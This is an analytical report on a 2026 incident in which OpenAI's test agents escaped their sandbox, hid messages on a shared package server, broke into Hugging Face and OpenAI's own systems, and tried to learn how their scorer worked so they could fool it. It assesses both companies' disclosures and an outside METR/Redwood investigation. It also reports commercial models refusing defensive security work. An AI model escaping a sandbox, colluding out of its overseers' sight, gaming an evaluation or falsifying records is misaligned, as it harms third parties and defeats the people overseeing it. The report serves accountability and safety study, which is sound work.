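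An outside investigation found a public copy of Hugging Face credentials that the company had missed. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which eight researchers published in September, decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents had left in public web links. Some of the code contained the credentials. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such links but did not know about this collection, which had stayed online for over two months. The company told the researchers that it already had the same material and had revoked the credentials in July. The oversight therefore did no known harm.

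Hugging Face's claim about public models is easier to believe now than on 16 July, because OpenAI had separate records of what its agents did and mentions no altered public model in its long account of the intrusion. It is less clear whether the agents tampered with public datasets. They used public datasets on the site to pass instructions and store stolen data, and OpenAI says they "repurposed" one public dataset repository for this. OpenAI does not say whose repository it was, and whether this counts as tampering depends on that.

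### The timeline of 27 July and OpenAI's figures

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave far more detail than the notice, including times to the minute and examples of the agents' commands. The security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced its summary a week later in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI's August report covers the same days from the attacker's side. In the comparison below, a worker is a program that processes users' datasets, a node is a machine that runs workers, and a cluster is a group of nodes that Hugging Face manages together.

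| | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July, via noze, Intelliway and Schneier | OpenAI, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | "Node-level access" and movement into "several internal clusters" | Control of 11 nodes; administrator rights across several clusters | Code run on 41 workers; control of at least one node; administrator-equivalent access to one cluster |
| Source code | Not mentioned | Agents gained permission to change it | Four private repositories downloaded; one private repository modified |
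| Customer data | Assessment unfinished | Five datasets, plus records of search queries | Private dataset rows and archives, some copied to public repositories |

The customer-data row mostly reflects later knowledge, since Hugging Face had said it was still checking whether customers were affected. noze concludes that they turned out to be unaffected, which is too generous, because Hugging Face itself said the agents reached some customer content, though not much.

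The company also corrected its description of the attack. On 16 July it wrote that the intruder had two ways of running code on its systems, but by 27 July it had found that one of them only let the intruder read files. The mistake had made the breach sound slightly worse, so self-interest doesn't explain it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also reported in July that Hugging Face and OpenAI described "a materially different attack path". Hugging Face had blamed a malicious dataset, while OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and an unknown flaw. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents had used both credentials and malicious datasets, so each company had first described the part it could see.

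Hugging Face chose the more flattering wording when it described detection. In the notice, it credited its AI-assisted monitoring with flagging the attack. Earlier in the notice, it listed among its improvements that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. According to noze, the company acknowledged in the timeline that several security tools had picked up signals during the attack, but that it had not ranked them as urgent enough or connected them. Hugging Face must have known much of this on 16 July, because it had already changed its alerts.

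Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts of what happened to the source code still don't quite match. According to noze's paraphrase, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). OpenAI says an agent modified a private repository and proposed a change, and that the branch was later deleted without reaching any product. Both accounts could be true if Hugging Face meant that no unauthorised changes or branches remained, but someone who read only its version might not realise that an agent had altered the code.

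On other points, Hugging Face admitted more serious failings than OpenAI had described. It reported that the attacker controlled more machines and had administrator rights over more clusters, and explained that a setup error had given those rights to a shared account. It also wrote that "the individual weaknesses were familiar" and that a capable human attacker could have exploited them. A company that wants to keep its customers would prefer to tell them that no ordinary defence could have stopped the attack, as the opening of the notice had suggested. Because these admissions went against Hugging Face's interests, they are some of the most believable statements in either report.

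Hugging Face also deserves credit for publishing the notice quickly, three days after the agents' last recorded action and before it knew whom it might be accusing or whether its customers' data was safe. It told users to replace their access tokens, which was sound advice because the agents had found 14 users' credentials in a single public dataset.

Hugging Face was less careful about marking corrections. Forlini reported that the company "quietly" changed the timeline on 29 July to make clear that the agents had not hacked Modal, a cloud company. They had used an unsecured program that one of Modal's customers was running there. Hugging Face also changed its description of the five customer datasets. An earlier version, which a forum user copied in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian), said they contained solutions to ExploitGym and a related test.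 The version Schneier quoted on 3 August said only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests. The new wording is more cautious and probably more accurate. The post links to a copy on GitHub, which tracks changes to files, but few people who read the first version will check there for edits.

The timeline also isn't fully independent of OpenAI, which contributed to it, according to Forlini. Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's blog post for how the agents escaped, so the companies' agreement on that part shouldn't count as confirmation. OpenAI was a customer, which gave Hugging Face some reason to be gentle. Delangue said on 21 July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, although the investigation had barely begun. But outsiders could examine some of the evidence themselves. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, the security firm HiddenLayer's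 companion to the timeline, draws on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories.

### The dispute over the open-weight model

The most contested part of the notice was the passage about the commercial models' refusals and the open-weight model used instead, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face wrote about 200 words on this experience and its lessons, and three sentences, about 70 words in total, on which data and credentials the intruder had reached. The company had a business interest in open models, and Delangue had already spoken out against US policies that would restrict them.

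Andreas Kirsch, who works for a competitor, alleged that the passage redirected attention from the breach. Press attention did shift to the model, which SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) named in its headline. Forlini wrote on 20 July that the company's use of a Chinese model had received even more attention than the attack. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, cited the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. By 3 August the model's role had been exaggerated in a headline for Udinmwen's *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (2026), according to which GLM-5.2 contained OpenAI's rogue model. Hugging Face had credited it only with analysing the logs.

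None of this shows that Hugging Face meant to distract anyone. It put the passage near the end, after the damage, the repairs and the advice to users, and included the caveat that it didn't oppose safeguards. It also raised the possibility that the attacker was using an open-weight model, which a company trying to promote such models might have left out. But the incident soon became promotional material. On 20 July Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's site to running an open model for cyber defence, called the episode a lesson that every corporate security team should act on "right now".

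Delangue defended the substance of the passage. He told Forlini that in the middle of an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", and that open models let defenders work without asking permission. Willison, an independent programmer, reached much the same view, and complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the break-in.

In the timeline, Hugging Face identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work". This is a weaker claim than the notice's "This did not work", since it implies that the models did some of the work. Naming the models also makes it a better claim, because Anthropic now knows which of its records to check.

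The notice's advice was one-sided because it didn't mention that defenders can also arrange unrestricted access to a commercial model before an attack. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access after the break-in. But that option wouldn't have met Hugging Face's other concern, keeping stolen credentials on its own machines. Kirsch seems right about where the attention went, but the refusals were a real problem for defenders, and Hugging Face had good reason to report them.

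## OpenAI's changing account of the same break-in

Between 21 July and 26 August 2026, OpenAI released a series of statements about the July break-in, each more complete than the last. Most of what it added made the company look worse. Little in the first statement was flatly false, but a reader who relied on it would have misunderstood how OpenAI discovered the break-in, how well it had isolated the test and how long its agents had been misbehaving.

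### Five weeks of statements

OpenAI (2026) published the first statement on 21 July under the headline *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The headline made OpenAI sound like a helper, though OpenAI admitted in the second sentence that its models were responsible. People in the industry soon asked for more information. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted "far more details", and John Schulman, a co-founder no longer at the company, who wanted a transcript.

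OpenAI added seven points to the post on 28 July and two more on 29 July. On 5 August two of its staff, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The fullest accounts of their talk are SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) and the timeline Willison built from the video in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The long technical report came out on 26 August with OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

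| | 21 July | 28 and 29 July | 5 August | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI found out | Its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | Nothing new | It saw the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials | An alert on 19 July about a different attack; link made on 20 July |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | None mentioned | Agents exchanged notes from May and took over a package server in early July | Staff also saw signs in late May and on 27 June |
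| Main model | "An even more capable pre-release model" | A prototype never meant for release | A "highly persistent" internal model | Comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved |
| Test environment | "Highly isolated" | No "direct" internet access | Agents first got online in late May | Many tests shared one server and one set of credentials |
| Other services | None mentioned as victims | Four accounts on four services | An outside storage account and a customer's application on Modal | Agents ran commands with full control inside the Modal customer's container |
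| OpenAI's own systems | Agents moved through the "research testing environment" | Nothing new | Agents gained administrator control of a cluster | Agents also read 956 stored secrets |

### Who discovered what

The claim that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" directly followed a description of the models running code on Hugging Face's servers, so most readers would have taken "this anomalous activity" to mean the break-in there.

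In August OpenAI described a different discovery. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July its monitoring tool raised an alert about accounts on Artifactory, the software that supplied the sandbox with code packages. By then, six days had passed since the agents' last recorded move against Hugging Face, and three since Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own computers, which the company says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

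OpenAI made the connection on 20 July with help from Hugging Face's records. Hugging Face's investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside storage account that the agents were using, in addition to the credentials that the company had already replaced.

On a generous reading, "this anomalous activity" means the agents' misbehaviour in general, which OpenAI's staff did discover with their own tool. The post also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its side. So the first wording was true but incomplete, and leaving out the dates favoured OpenAI by allowing readers to think it had caught its models during the attack. An unfinished investigation doesn't explain the omission, because OpenAI didn't need weeks of forensic work to establish when its own alert had gone off.

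None of the July updates added those dates. On 29 July Forlini still listed the date OpenAI realised its role as an open question. By then Reuters had found two people who said the company realised only after Hugging Face's announcement, as Fox Business recounted in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The anonymous sources were right about the order of events. If anything, the headline understated the delay, since the August report says OpenAI made the link twelve days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July.

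### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's July statements left out that it had already dealt with a serious compromise of the same package server. The Black Hat talk first made public both that compromise and the discovery that agents on separate tasks had been leaving each other messages on the server. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reported that the agents had worked together for months before the attack.

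The August report added that staff had twice seen part of this and let the work continue. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

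The agents' traffic then crashed the server late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the next day found that somebody had administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

Press accounts of the Black Hat talk made the July repair sound more deliberate than it was. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cleared the message board" and patched the flaw. OpenAI's August blog post explained that rebuilding the server had cleared the board as a side effect. The distinction matters because a team that had set out to remove the board would probably have checked whether the agents were building another.

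OpenAI also wrote that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. This is compatible with the June episode only because it refers to "leaders", since people below them had known for more than a week. Either those people didn't pass it on, or nobody acted when they did. OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how it "escalated early warning signs", but only in the blog post.

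The two documents of 26 August also differ in how they describe OpenAI's response. The report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". The blog post's wording admits a fault, whereas the report's says only that a faster response was possible. OpenAI has not explained the difference. Lawyers may have had more say over the report, or the difference could be accidental. The blog post is the better source to quote on the company's view of its own responsibility.

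The starting date is also uncertain. The main text of the report begins with a blocked agent that wrote a file to Artifactory on 8 May, and Willison's timeline of the talk includes the same event. But a table at the back dates the first known case of an agent writing such a file to 20 April. OpenAI doesn't explain what that earlier agent was doing, and its activity may have been harmless.

OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the June alert. Hugging Face had no record of it, and no outsider could have inferred it from the attack. The admission is easy to believe because it hurts OpenAI and doesn't promote its products, but it wasn't entirely voluntary. State attorneys general had already told the company to preserve its documents, so it had reason to expect that the alert would become public anyway.

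Other warnings became public only through the press. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported on 29 September that two employees had warned top executives months before the break-in. According to Business Standard's copy of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), they worried in emails that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

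The August report contains none of this, but the accompanying blog post indirectly supports the two employees, since OpenAI admitted there that its monitors of the models' written reasoning were not running on the tests in question. The omission also changes whom a reader would blame. OpenAI wrote that staff failed to see what scattered signals meant, whereas the newspaper reported that executives heard a specific concern about monitoring and put the release schedule first. Both accounts can be true, and OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing its processes separately. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced staff complaints about security back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, but complaints that old are weak evidence about this particular failure.

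### The unreleased model

On 21 July, OpenAI's phrase "an even more capable pre-release model" suggested that the company was about to sell something stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest public model. A week later, OpenAI wrote that the model was "an internal-only research prototype" and that it had never meant to release it. "Pre-release" was the wrong word, and OpenAI presumably knew its own plans when it used it. The mistake isn't obviously self-serving, because it made the company's next product sound both impressive and responsible for hacking Hugging Face.

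OpenAI's correction was explicit, which counts in its favour, but it was narrowly worded. OpenAI wrote that no models planned for upcoming release "were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". That wording left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part but was already on sale, although the tested version had fewer safeguards. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and another copied private data into a public dataset. The wording also left out the attack on OpenAI's own systems. In August the company disclosed that a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI stressed that this model and Astra had gone through different late-stage training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. Even so, customers waiting for Astra would have wanted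 to know in July that a related model had done this.

OpenAI's claim on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype was also slightly premature, at least for closely related models. According to the August report, staff found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI may not have known about that version when it published the July update, and outsiders learned of it only through the later report.

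### The "highly isolated" test environment

OpenAI's description of the test environment held up worst. On 21 July it wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment", with network access limited to installing software packages. OpenAI published this sixteen days after its own responders had found agents in control of the server that supplied those packages. The present tense makes the sentence a general description of how OpenAI runs such tests, and it may be a fair statement of what the designers intended.

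The environment was not designed to be very isolated, either. Many tests used the same Artifactory server with the same credentials, and agents could write files there that agents in other tests could read, so no agent had to exploit a flaw to start the message board. Some other research work on the same platform had permission to reach the internet through a separate service. On 28 July OpenAI wrote, accurately, that the test gave the models no "direct" internet access, but it mentioned the weak point, indirect access through a shared server, only in the next sentence.

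In the August report's list of repairs, OpenAI acknowledged that blocking direct access "proved insufficient" when agents could reach shared services. Yet in a heading near the front, it wrote that it conducted such tests "in a secure environment". The heading may refer to what staff believed at the time, but the pages after it describe two takeovers of the server in under three weeks.

OpenAI's first description of the escape route also doesn't match its later one. On 21 July it wrote that the agents moved from machine to machine inside its research environment until they reached one with internet access. By August, its account was that the agents had got online by making Artifactory fetch things for them, and that the spread through OpenAI's machines belonged mainly to a separate attack. The company may have conflated the two attacks, which would be an understandable mistake one day after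 discovering the link, but it never marked the change as a correction.

### Other services and OpenAI's own computers

OpenAI's first post named only Hugging Face as an outside victim. On 28 July the company added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and into "a few accounts" during other tests. It said the agents had used one of the four as a relay and another to store data, and had only read from the remaining two.

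The relay appears to be the Modal customer's program that Hugging Face described in its timeline. If so, OpenAI's July wording was too mild. OpenAI wrote then of credentials "at the account-level", but in August it reported that an agent had exploited the application and taken full control inside the customer's container. OpenAI still hasn't named the company whose service stored the data, and the August report doesn't return to the two accounts that the agents only read. Protecting a victim is a good reason to withhold its name, but it also means there is no victim's version of those cases, so readers have only OpenAI's word that the damage was small. The report also omits the German wiki affair, which OpenAI acknowledged ten days later.

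OpenAI volunteered the most information when describing the attack on its own computers. The agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. They also created entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research systems to the internet. OpenAI does not say whether anyone outside used them.

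The number 956 appears only in the table of events at the back, where reporters found it, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* shows. In the main text, OpenAI wrote more vaguely that the agents had gained access to "authentication tokens" for several services. OpenAI also wrote that it stopped the tests "shortly after investigating the initial alert". According to the table, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. That is respectable for a human team on a Sunday, but the agents did some of their worst damage in that time.

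OpenAI states that all this had "no impact" on customer data. This is a stronger claim than "no evidence of impact", and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. The claim is plausible because the agents were in research systems and looking for test answers, but customers should still treat it as a conclusion OpenAI drew from its own logs.

### The hundredfold reassurance

Customers would wonder whether the ChatGPT they use could carry out a similar break-in. OpenAI said the models in the tests ran without the safeguards on its products. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It reported that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production "harness and system prompt", meaning the software around the model and its standing instructions.

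OpenAI did not give the number of runs, the rates before and after, or the models it tested. The word "can" suggests that this was the best of several results. Five pages later in the report, the company described what looks like the same finding, a drop to less than one per cent of the baseline. This time it attributed the drop to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, and called the experiments preliminary. Either OpenAI ran two experiments with nearly identical results, or one passage names the wrong product. The blog post gives the ChatGPT version and omits "preliminary".

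Measuring rare behaviour takes many runs. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. OpenAI did not publish how often the model attacked outside computers without the safeguards, so the starting rates here are hypothetical. If it did so in half of its runs, a hundredfold drop would leave a rate of 0.5%, and OpenAI would need about 600 runs with no attacks to show it. If the starting rate was 5%, it would need about 6,000.

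A hundredfold drop could also be too small, even if it is real. A provider that runs a model millions of times will still see rare behaviour, and in July one agent's discovery spread to the others through the message board. The reassurance also doesn't cover research runs, where the break-in happened and where OpenAI switches off some safeguards on purpose. For those runs, OpenAI's plans for stricter isolation and monitoring are more relevant than its system prompt.

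OpenAI similarly claimed that if its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning had been running in July, it "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company wrote that it had used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. A monitor should do well on a case its makers studied while improving it, so the result can't show how well it would do on the next incident.

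An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The June alert reached people who understood roughly what the agents were doing, and they let the run continue. OpenAI now requires staff who receive a severe alert to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the problem better than the monitor does.

Instructions to stay within bounds and a second model checking risky actions probably do help, as OpenAI suggests. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it, and chose which result to publish. It could easily address most of this concern by publishing the number of runs and the two rates, or by letting the outside reviewers it already works with repeat the test.

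### An invitation to apply

OpenAI closed its first post with something close to a sales pitch. It reproduced a chart from the UK government's AI testing institute showing how well recent models carry out long cyberattacks and wrote that the incident implied such abilities "do apply in real-world settings". It then encouraged other defenders "to apply for trusted access and experiment with these models now". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the argument the same day.

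The advice is reasonable, since defenders need strong models. But OpenAI gave it in a post announcing that its models had broken into another company, and used the break-in as proof of how good the models were when it invited applications. Hugging Face did much the same for open-weight models in its own notice. Neither company had to include product advice. OpenAI was later more restrained. Dalton told the Black Hat audience to try both frontier and open-weight models, and the August report recommends AI for defence without asking anyone to apply.

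### CrowdStrike's two roles

On 29 July OpenAI wrote that it was working with outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, "to validate our understanding" of what the models had done. In the August report, OpenAI also listed CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel", so legal privilege may cover its findings. A firm can both assist counsel and provide an independent check, but OpenAI never said which findings CrowdStrike had validated or whether CrowdStrike had disagreed with any, and OpenAI published no report by the firm.

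CrowdStrike also does business with OpenAI. On 2 September, a week after the report came out, CrowdStrike (2026) announced an expanded partnership to sell protection to companies that use OpenAI's Codex agents and to bring an OpenAI cyber model to its own platform. The press release quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. CrowdStrike had also used models from OpenAI's trusted access programme to search for software flaws. None of this suggests that it got anything wrong, and a firm with its reputation would be foolish to approve findings it knew to be false. But readers should treat CrowdStrike as OpenAI's adviser and business partner. Its involvement is some reason to believe that competent people looked at the logs, but little reason to believe that they would have told the public about a problem.

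### What the August report leaves out

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had left out the prompt, the instructions its researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use as they are or rewrite. OpenAI did not answer her question about this. The omission is serious because without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay inside the sandbox. Disobeying an explicit instruction would call for a different fix than ignoring a limit the models were supposed to infer.

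Forlini also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the report contained "essentially no verbatim model reasoning" and no reasoning by employees.

The first complaint is a fair criticism of the report but not of OpenAI, which quoted the agents at length in a blog post the same day. Some of the quotations are damaging. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went on to consider the goal anyway. Other agents refused to join in. OpenAI chose these excerpts, so they show that such reasoning occurred but not how common it was. OpenAI also gave outside investigators about 1,300 full transcripts, which is a much better test of its candour than anything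 it could have quoted.

The complaint about employees is harder to answer. OpenAI quoted its agents' thoughts but not those of the on-call staff who let the June run continue, or of whoever approved the restart on 7 July. It didn't say what they knew, whom they told or whether they were under deadline pressure. Protecting junior staff from public blame is a decent reason not to name them, but OpenAI could have explained the decisions without names. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) identified several missed chances to spot the activity and found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the attack.

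OpenAI handled the form of its disclosures better than their content. It publicly named its own models one day after making the link, when it could have left Hugging Face uninformed for weeks. It also dated its July updates and placed them above the original text. Passages that Willison copied on 22 July match the later page, so OpenAI doesn't appear to have rewritten them. Dubach argues that such changes aren't a failure of public reporting, because a dated correction preserves what a company knew and when. He is right, and OpenAI did better here than Hugging Face, which edited its timeline with less notice. Because OpenAI dated its updates, readers can also see that it updated the page twice without correcting the sentence about discovering the activity "internally".

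## The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

On 26 August, the day OpenAI released its technical report, three outside researchers published a 91-page account of what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI had let them read unreleased transcripts. Their findings about the agents are mostly solid, and some are more damaging than what OpenAI wrote. But OpenAI had a large say in which questions the researchers could answer, so readers can learn little from the findings about how the company behaved.

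### The terms of engagement

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe an agreement that at first gave them two days at OpenAI's offices, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July. OpenAI later invited them back for 5 and 6 August and for 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days.

The agreement allowed the team to investigate seven questions. Six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. These resemble questions in a post on how outsiders could investigate such incidents, which METR had published the day before the agreement. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement left out three topics from METR's post: whether the misbehaviour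 was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.

OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It told the team that a model had first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The transcripts support the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. The period excludes the message boards that agents had used since May and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster after 13 July. Almost everything the team read dates from 7 July or later.

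METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. This is less of a conflict than it sounds, because the team spent the credits on analysing OpenAI's records. OpenAI's right to redact matters more. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the team's private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred. The team paraphrased some of the others and left out one passage because nobody was sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

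The team also couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked access to the model, even for its own researchers. That seems a sensible precaution, but it kept the team from testing, for example, whether a clearer instruction would have stopped the agents.

### What the team found

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress who had been pressing OpenAI for its logs, wrote to the company on 2 September that the incident was far larger than its first disclosures had suggested (Casar, 2026).

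The team also changed the accepted explanation of why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI had presented the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. But the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task. They hesitated to use this method because they believed that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the transcripts, so the agents could have handed in their answers without the attack.

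Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged that its author had been repeating the old explanation since the attack. The evidence for the new one is good but less clear-cut than the headline suggests. The team had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Agents that joined during that hour also may not represent the ones that started the attack.

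OpenAI's first explanation was therefore more incomplete than false. The new explanation makes its models look worse, because an agent aiming to fool its examiner is more worrying than one aiming to copy the answers. OpenAI could have tried to use its redaction right to keep this out, but evidently didn't.

The team also reported some of the prompt's contents, which OpenAI's report had left out. The prompt required the agents to attack each target using only one particular flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method, so the agents broke an explicit rule. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had also told them to stay inside the sandbox, but some of them understood that limit anyway. One reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. The team found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none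 that did so.

The test contributed to the cheating. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI had asked the team to add the question of whether the test played a part. The answer suits the company because it moves some of the blame to a test that academics designed, but it also fits what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

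### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

The team didn't have direct access to OpenAI's systems, so it had to ask for records, and OpenAI decided how to search for them. The results changed a great deal between visits.

| Visit | Records the team had | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
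| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | The set covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | Another 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had | The set was nearly complete, and agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a reasonable way to find the most important events quickly, but a bad way to find out how many agents took part or what the others were doing. 285 transcripts were too few to show that 700 agents had joined the attack, and the search mostly found agents whose actions OpenAI already knew to look for.

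After the first visit, the team sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data but said it was willing to publish without that data if the report explained what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, on the grounds that collecting it would take too long.

During the second visit, the team tested how complete its set was. It took a random sample of 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agent that had written each of the 15. It found the agent behind only three. With so small a sample, this result is compatible with a set that covered anywhere from 4% to 48% of the attack messages. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages, found the agents behind 25% of them and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The company thus confirmed that the records it had supplied were inadequate.

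OpenAI then used a much simpler search for every transcript from the test that mentioned the main message board between 7 and 13 July. Most of the published analysis uses this larger set. If the team had stopped after its original two days, or had accepted the first set without testing it, it would have missed the falsified records and had no good estimate of the size of the attack. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back, but it could have chosen not to.

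### What 100 messages can establish

The team repeated its test on the final set. It drew 100 messages at random from those that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out file transfers, and had an AI model search the transcripts for the author of each. The model traced 99 of the messages to agents in the set. It found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, and only the agent for the other six. It couldn't find the author of the remaining message.

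Suppose these agents wrote a share *p* of all such messages. The chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least 99 of theirs is

*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100 × *p*⁹⁹ × (1 − *p*)

A result this high would occur in about one in 3,000 samples if the true share were 90%, and in about 4% of samples if it were 95%. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 94.6% to almost 100%. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is a fair best guess, but it is slightly more than can be established from a sample of 100.

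The 93 exact matches indicate how complete the transcripts are, since a transcript can belong to the right agent and still have pieces missing. The interval for exact matches runs from 86% to 97%, which fits the team's estimate that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the missing activity was lost when an agent's computing environment crashed and restarted from an earlier state. Some transcripts also seem to end too soon, for unknown reasons.

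A sample of this size is good evidence that the team saw most of what happened, but it can't rule out that they missed something rare and serious. Agents posted roughly 63,000 messages other than files. If one in a thousand, or about 63, concerned some especially harmful plan, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 90% of the time. Agents that posted more were also more likely to appear in the sample, and an agent that read the board without posting couldn't appear at all.

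The test also does not cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication on Artifactory, which the team found plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also shared files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, but the team's searches suggest that these carried only a small part of the traffic.

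### Analysis by a model that had taken part

Semafor estimated that the transcripts were as long as roughly 10,000 novels, which was too much for three people to read in six days. The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had made up about 5% of the attackers. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers also found hard to check.

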